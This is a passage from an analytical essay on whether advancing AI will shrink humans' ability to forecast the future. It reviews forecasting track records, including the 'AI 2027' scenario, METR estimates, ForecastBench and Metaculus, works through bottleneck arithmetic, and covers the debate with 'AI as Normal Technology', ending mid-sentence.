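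Deutsch could answer that a trend is not an explanation and may stop at any time. The historian Henry Adams illustrates the danger. He started from the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). But a skill score depends only on probabilities and outcomes, so a forecaster whose "prophecies" keep beating the base rate has foresight in the sense that matters here, even without a good explanation for them.

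Deutsch's argument is strongest when the question itself requires a concept that nobody has. In 1900, nobody could have estimated the probability of nuclear power. Someone could still have made a vague but useful forecast, such as the probability that an energy source not yet in use would supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2000.

Popper's argument applied equally well in 1900, so it gives no reason to expect foresight to end specifically when greater minds arrive. It does give a reason to worry about faster progress, because the faster people or machines make discoveries, the sooner one that the forecaster could not have known about will affect a forecast.

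### How speed uses up foresight

Fisher and Severini found that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree about the right time frame for predicting technology. If forecasts fail because of the number of discoveries made before their target date, calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how far ahead people can forecast.

Suppose people can forecast some set of questions across ten years of progress at today's pace, and that only the amount of progress matters, not how long it takes. If progress becomes ten times faster, those ten years of progress fit into one calendar year. The forecasting horizon then shrinks from ten years to one, even though nothing has become harder to understand and the forecasters are as good as before.

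The pace could also rise gradually. If it starts at today's level and doubles every year, the progress made in the next T years, measured in years at today's pace, is

(2^T − 1) / ln 2

The first year contains about 1.4 years of progress, the second 2.9 and the third 5.8, which adds up to just over ten. People could therefore see about three calendar years ahead. If they looked again in later years, they would find:

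| When they look | Pace (today = 1) | How far ahead they can see | Where their horizon lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 3.0 years | Year 3.0 |
| Year 1 | 2 | 2.2 years | Year 3.2 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 1.5 years | Year 3.5 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 0.9 years | Year 3.9 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 0.3 years | Year 5.3 |

At first, the furthest date people can forecast hardly moves as they approach it, so for a couple of years it would look much like Vinge's wall. Once they pass that original date, they can still forecast ahead, but only by months. Steady doubling shortens foresight but never creates a date that nobody can see past. A fixed wall would require something like the growth equation with a positive *a*, in which progress becomes infinite on a certain date.

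Better forecasting would help less than one might hope. If people learned to forecast across 100 years' worth of progress instead of ten, they would see about six calendar years ahead instead of three. Each additional year contains twice as much progress as the one before, so the forecasting horizon grows only logarithmically, as it does in weather forecasting.

The assumption that only the amount of progress matters is false for many questions. A pregnancy takes nine months however fast physics advances, and a country that holds elections every four years may keep doing so. For such questions, a tenfold speed-up might reduce foresight only slightly. The assumption fits best where each step depends on the last discovery, as in predicting which computer chips will be on sale. Most questions are a mixture. Which countries will have nuclear weapons, for example, depends on technology, but also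 on alliances and grudges that may change no faster than before.

So speed alone could produce much of the experience that Vinge described, even if the machines were only weakly superhuman, thinking like people but faster. This complicates the test suggested by Hanson's objection, comparing forecasts with the same lead time. Suppose greater minds arrive in 2035 and make progress ten times faster. A ten-year forecast made in 2030 would have to span five ordinary years and five fast ones, or 55 years of progress at the old pace. It could fail badly even if the new minds were no harder to predict than human ones.

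A fairer test would compare forecasts that span equal amounts of progress. If progress is steady until the start of 2035 and then becomes ten times faster, a forecast made in 2030 about the middle of 2035 spans as much progress as a ten-year forecast made in 2010. Researchers would first have to agree on how to measure progress, since patents could give a different answer from computing power. But if the 2030 forecasts did much worse than the 2010 ones under every reasonable measure, faster progress would not explain the difference, and the most likely remaining cause would be the new minds.

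## How well AI progress has been forecast so far

A prediction horizon caused by machines should appear first in forecasts about those machines. As the horizon approached, forecasts about AI with the same lead time would become less accurate from one round to the next. To test this properly, researchers would need many forecasts on similar questions whose answers are now known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

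AI forecasters also predict different things. Some extend the trend in a measurement, such as a test score. Others predict when AI will have a capability, such as doing a researcher's whole job, or what social consequences it will have, such as unemployment.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the window has four years left. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters now expect, Vinge will have predicted it correctly more than thirty years in advance. That would not establish forecasting skill, because it is only one forecast and a 25-year window is fairly easy to hit.

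In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, so somebody who predicted this in 1960 expected it between 1975 and 1985. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

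Long before any machine came close to AGI, forecasters showed no sign of skill at predicting when it would arrive. The date may already have been beyond the limit of their foresight, even without a superintelligence to make the future harder to predict. Anyone who claims that foresight about AI is now getting worse has to compare it with this poor record.

The best evidence from the 2020s comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers. On these, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

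Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. They had forecast the best score any AI would reach by June 2025 on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Treated as three yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.50, where lower is better and answering 50% each time would score 0.25. However, the three test scores rose together as language models improved, so the results were closer to one surprise than to three. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

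### Forecasts made in 2025

The institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, and others from the same period, with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress on the two tests in the table than most members did.

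| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
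| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large by now (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

The forecasts that missed in the first five rows all predicted slower progress than occurred. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

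The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

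Forecasts of social consequences look much better, but it is harder to give the forecasters credit for them. In nearly every year, the base rate predicts no large change in GDP. Many of the people who predicted this also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so they may have been right about the economy because they made two offsetting mistakes, underestimating AI progress and overestimating how quickly AI changes an economy. Todd expected fairly fast progress and still wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. That forecast was a better test of understanding because it separated what machines can do from what employers do with them.

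Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Extinction is a narrower event than catastrophe and should be less likely, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between these figures.

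### How the "AI 2027" scenario has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers thought it implausibly fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of real events against their own scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they gave the quantitative predictions a score of about 0.65 and found most of the qualitative ones on pace. In July they raised the quantitative score to about 0.75.

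At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, a step that it placed 20 months ahead would take about 31 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The result depends on how they combined the predictions, since averaging over individual predictions rather than categories gave 0.75 in February. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, by Todd's account.

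These scores cover the part of the scenario in which people still do most of the research. The scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after that, and a good forecasting record on the earlier part is only modest evidence for them.

### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters who give a date for "AGI" often mean different events. The dates in this table are all for some form of very capable AI.

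| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines have the ability, and the economy also puts them to work | Median of 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
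| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |

The first two dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. In a single year, the median date had also moved 13 years earlier for machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. Machines had improved in that year, but hardly enough to explain a 48-year change, so many respondents must have been unsure of their answers.

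The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

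Less than three months later, they moved their forecasts earlier. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

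The 1.7 is an estimate rather than a measurement. It is four fifths of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, or about 2^0.8. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 for the bottom of that range and 2.4 for the top. At 1.2, the August model might have needed little correction.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple methods that do not depend on the full model. One extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated and gives late 2027. Another extrapolates employees' reports of their own productivity and gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These dates differ by well over a year, even though the event is forecast to be only one or two years away.

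Others also moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), a November story for the news site Defense One. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists further revisions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many sceptics remain. He describes the revisions as responses to METR's estimate. If the forecasters were all persuaded by that estimate, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

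### The break in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a measurement that seemed to point the same way. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece of text probability p, the loss on that piece is −ln p. Researchers average this over the sample, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

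In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. He published it because he wants developers to use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

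A fall of 0.022 means the model typically gives the correct next piece about 2% more probability, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% more. On the fitted lines, the nine months after the break brought more improvement than five years at the old rate. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old line would have been badly wrong by the autumn, despite being based on three years of steady data.

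The cause of the break is still unsettled. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten, and someone who knew about OpenAI's troubles could have expected some kind of jump. gw presents this as the simplest explanation to rule out, not as established fact.

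Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning.

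Measures of ability give a different date for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a break in four such measures. It found an acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but a single straight line best fitted one of the four measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's posts, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, with OpenAI's models starting to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If Anthropic merely made the same change to its training a year later, AI's help with research explains less of its acceleration than METR supposed, and the case for 2027 is weaker.

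### Poor models or a shrinking horizon

When forecasters move a date by years within a few months, they may be reaching the limit of foresight, or they may just have had a poor model. The errors should differ in the two cases. Forecasts beyond the limit contain no information, so no rule could make them useful. A poor model tends to be wrong in a regular way that people can discover and correct.

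Most forecasting errors since 2022 have been systematic. Todd traces his own to two mistakes. He had assumed that progress might fall back from the faster trend that began in 2024, and he had misread test scores, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both by the end of 2025 and reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. He suggests an even simpler correction for company leaders' forecasts, which is to assume that what they expect in six months will take six to 18. So far, events have mostly taken the form described in the "AI 2027" scenario, but they have come later.

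Such corrections are hard to make in time. METR tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time during 2025 was nearer 135 days. If that faster rate continued, a forecaster who used the old one would predict about half the true task length after one year and about a quarter of it after two. But expecting a bigger jump would also have been wrong. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that AI might handle eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and it did not. Anyone who now corrects for years of underestimates by extending OpenAI's steep line could overshoot if gw is right.

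Some evidence does favour a shrinking horizon. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and has estimated the times for the rest. Forecasters need such measurements to extend a trend. However, the difficulty is partly a fault of the tests, which a longer set of tasks would fix.

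Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model and considered changing its settings and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Their case is the most troubling one for foresight because they failed to predict AI's effect on AI research, the feedback that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. However, one wrong forecast, judged against an uncertain estimate, cannot show that this feedback is unpredictable.

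At lead times of one to three years, people forecast AI badly in both 2022 and 2025, and they erred in the same direction both times. Poor models would produce this pattern, and there is no clear sign that forecasting skill declined. AI also improved faster in the later period, so forecasters had more progress to predict in each calendar year and would have made somewhat larger errors even if they were just as skilled. No one has yet tested whether anybody can forecast AI's social consequences ten years ahead.

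### Machines as forecasters

AI may also improve the forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. At the time, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, their benchmark. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. Cowen's forecast now looks far better than Silver's.

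ForecastBench uses two types of question. Dataset questions ask about published series of numbers, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and forecasters can do well on them by looking up past figures and working out base rates. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events that call for judgment. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It was the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

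The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for people and machines having answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

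*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) describes a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so they could do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not beat it either. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the crowd's judgment more than the forecaster's.

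The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten of the site's professional forecasters. The score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the AI team did worse.

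| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every machine, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged them close, with AI holding five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition.

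Machines that match people on these questions do not yet let anyone forecast further ahead. The Cassi system that Dominus examined dates from 10 May 2026, so by July its results could only cover questions that closed within about two months. Nobody has shown that a machine can forecast five or ten years ahead better than people can, and a live test would take that long. Researchers could instead ask a machine about past events as if they had not happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, cautions against trusting such results because information about the outcome often leaks into the test, so a machine that has read about an election may remember the result instead of forecasting it.

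Machines do have an immediate advantage in speed. The 2022 tournament took about four months, and forecasts made that slowly soon go out of date when AI is improving fast. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started a dashboard on which several leading models continually update their estimates of catastrophic risks, so people can now see the estimates change almost as the news arrives. People have to decide whether to trust these estimates mainly by looking at how well such models predict share prices and elections a few weeks ahead.

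## A world with AGI that remains forecastable

AGI, superintelligence and lost foresight can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. The two with superintelligence but no AGI are impossible if AGI only has to match ordinary people across a wide range of tasks, since a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all domains. They are possible under OpenAI's charter, which requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", because somebody could build a superintelligence that only answers questions.

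Every forecaster can predict only so far ahead, so the table needs a standard for when foresight counts as lost. We count it as lost when well-informed people can no longer beat the base rate on questions and at lead times where they used to.

| AGI | Superintelligence | Foresight lost | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Machines stay below the human level, and forecasters do about as well as they used to |
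| No | No | Yes | A ruinous war makes forecasts worthless |
| Yes | No | No | Machines match people, but economies and governments change at a familiar pace |
| Yes | No | Yes | Millions of fast human-level machines make discoveries sooner than forecasters can allow for |
| Yes | Yes | No | A superintelligence pursues a goal that people know, by means they expect |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Vinge's singularity |

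If a world can have AGI and remain forecastable, then AGI alone does not bring about a singularity in the horizon sense. It also matters how long the world stays forecastable. If a laboratory built an AGI in March and a superintelligence in June, accurate forecasts for April would not be very reassuring.

### What such a world needs

The machine-centred definitions don't specify how quickly an AGI would change the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out three claims that many people who work on AI now accept: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress; that this will soon produce superintelligence; and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades. Williams observes that each claim combines a direction with a view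 about speed and scale. A person can accept all three directions, reject the speeds, and expect to live with AGI for a long time before anything more capable appears.

For a world with AGI to stay forecastable, therefore, AI research must speed itself up only weakly or slowly. Some conditions outside the laboratory must also hold, and the first is slow adoption. If hospitals take 15 years to adopt a new tool, most of the tools they will use in 2036 are already running somewhere in 2026, where a forecaster can study them.

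For a world with AGI to remain forecastable, there must also be some bottlenecks that even very good thinking can't remove. Learning whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find another measure that doctors trust. Institutions must also continue to shape what happens. Records of past elections help people predict the next one only if it takes place under similar rules and the winner still has the power to make some decisions.

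### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. Machines could do 90 weeks of the work, such as reading, calculation and programming, and the researchers spend the other ten weeks waiting for laboratory results. If machines do their part 100 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 0.9 and the whole project takes 10.9 weeks, which is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the ten weeks of waiting, so the project can never run more than ten times faster.

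Computer scientists know the general formula as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster it runs, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share that speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, reducing the share of work left to humans speeds up a project more than making the machines even faster. If machines do 90% of the work, going from 100 times faster to infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up only from about 9.2 to 10, while increasing their share to 99% raises the maximum speed-up to 100. The formula treats the human share as fixed, but in practice a good enough machine might choose its experiments so well that the project needs fewer of them.

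*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, yet METR later estimated that the company's AI progress was only about twice as fast as before. If programming were all of AI research and Claude did its share instantly, research would go five times faster. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the speedup that would result if AI instantly did 41% of the work. The gap may exist because programming is a modest part of AI research, or because people still spend a lot of time specifying and checking what Claude writes. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

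A limit on the speed of research is not enough to keep the future forecastable. If only the amount of research matters, a ninefold speedup would still shrink a ten-year forecasting horizon to about 13 months. Delays before laboratory advances reach everyone else do more to preserve foresight.

For example, suppose a medicine takes four years to discover, eight to test on patients and eight more to reach most of the people who need it. Making discovery 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 years to about 16, which makes the whole process only about 1.25 times faster. Laboratories might discover far more medicines, but these would have to wait for trials, and anyone could read about the trials years before the medicines reached a pharmacy.

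Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that trials limit how fast AI can improve medicine, but they want people to ask next whether testing could be faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. In the example, cutting the trials to two years would reduce the total to ten years. This kind of bottleneck makes the future easier to predict while it lasts, but somebody may be working to remove it.

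### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption by people and organizations, which is slower. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan illustrates the progression with language models, then AI code editors, then individuals who make simple apps with them, and finally extremely personalized software.

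AI benefits or harms people mostly when somebody uses it, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to come slowly even if the methods improve very fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly a forecast. They aim to describe the "median outcome" and give no probabilities, but say they have made predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. By the summer of 2026 the best machines had roughly matched professional forecasters, so the prediction still narrowly holds.

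In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that people keep AI under control as a tool, and they stress that institutions could choose very different futures. This makes it harder to judge their view by what happens. If change were rapid because governments had removed every safeguard, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that governments had ignored their advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide acknowledges that a slowly changing world can still be unpredictable. AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people had predicted did not come. The guide says that the social effects of AI three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", even if AI stops improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual users to change their habits slowly but predictably. Institutional reform is much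 less certain. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, and nobody could have used the quality of the available computers to predict when it would be replaced.

Slow adoption mostly preserves foresight about the pace of change and about totals such as economic growth. "AI 2027" asked what the world would look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. Someone who expected slow adoption in 2005 might similarly have been right about economic growth over the next decade but quite wrong about how social media would affect teenagers.

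Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which much of people's work consists of controlling it, but they write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. As in Popper's argument, this limit comes from inventions that nobody has made yet, and it would exist even without minds greater than ours. They expect to see further once the world they describe has arrived.

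Whether that world contains AGI depends on the definition. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. Machines that could make those decisions would surely be close to AGI, even if people only let them advise. Narayanan and Kapoor resist the label because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so no laboratory could create it on its own.

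### The argument with the authors of "AI 2027"

A few months later the AI Futures Project, which had published "AI 2027", replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

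The AI Futures Project answered that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users will set the pace. In one study, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. But that figure measures use, not changes in how medicine works. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still has to see the patient, and the plan may not change.

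The reply is more persuasive about a few users. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most, and that the companies can adopt their own models almost at once. A small group of fast adopters could make forecasts unreliable for everyone else. If one army used AI to gain a decisive advantage, slow adoption in other fields, such as dentistry, would hardly matter.

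They also disagreed about how fast machines can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games in hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars, which took over two decades because developers could not safely let them make mistakes on public roads. The AI Futures Project replied that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need decades. This answers the claim that learning must be slow, but a car that learned quickly would still have to be proven safe. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a regulator needs evidence from a great many miles to know that a car is safer than a human driver.

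Part of the AI Futures Project's reply depends on superintelligence, not just AGI. The group expects AI companies to overcome the remaining bottlenecks once they have superintelligence, for instance by using it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, superintelligence would end a forecastable period that might have continued if machines had only matched people.

In November 2025, the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, "things would not be normal at all". In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, their view would have failed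 or stopped being useful.

This concession narrows the range of AGI for which "AI as Normal Technology" is a guide. A Competent AGI, in Google DeepMind's terms, need only match the median skilled adult, so it could fall well short of matching top humans at nearly everything. Between those two levels, both teams expect fairly gradual change, though the "AI 2027" team thinks it may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

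In the joint statement, both teams forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that the world in early 2029 would look basically the same, and that AI would not by then be able to discover new science independently. They also thought AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Eleven months after the statement, OpenAI released its mathematical papers. The shared forecast about science already looks too cautious, although it is debatable whether the AI worked independently, since people had chosen the problems.

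In the statement, the three "AI 2027" authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. A year later, their group expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Narayanan has changed his view less, but he now attaches a condition. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

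Narayanan explains why in a later note on Anthropic's own automation figures. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize. He points out that software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release products only moderately faster.

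By Amdahl's law, if this in-between work takes up 5% of the time, no machine can make the whole process more than 20 times faster. Yet Narayanan also argues that the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that regulators should focus on any process that would close the loop without people. He evidently thinks the bottleneck could be removed, so the forecast depends on companies and regulators choosing to keep people involved even when removing them would be faster.

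Machines have not yet closed that loop. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents produced in an open-ended test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from a new Epoch AI test.

### GATE and its assumptions

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models the economics of automation in more detail, using a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run online. The first part of the simulation turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of hardware and software. The second part turns effective compute into a share of work tasks that AI can do and a supply of digital workers to do them. The third calculates how much the economy produces with AI, human labour and capital. Some of that output pays for more AI, and the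 cycle repeats.

Users can change the assumptions, including these:

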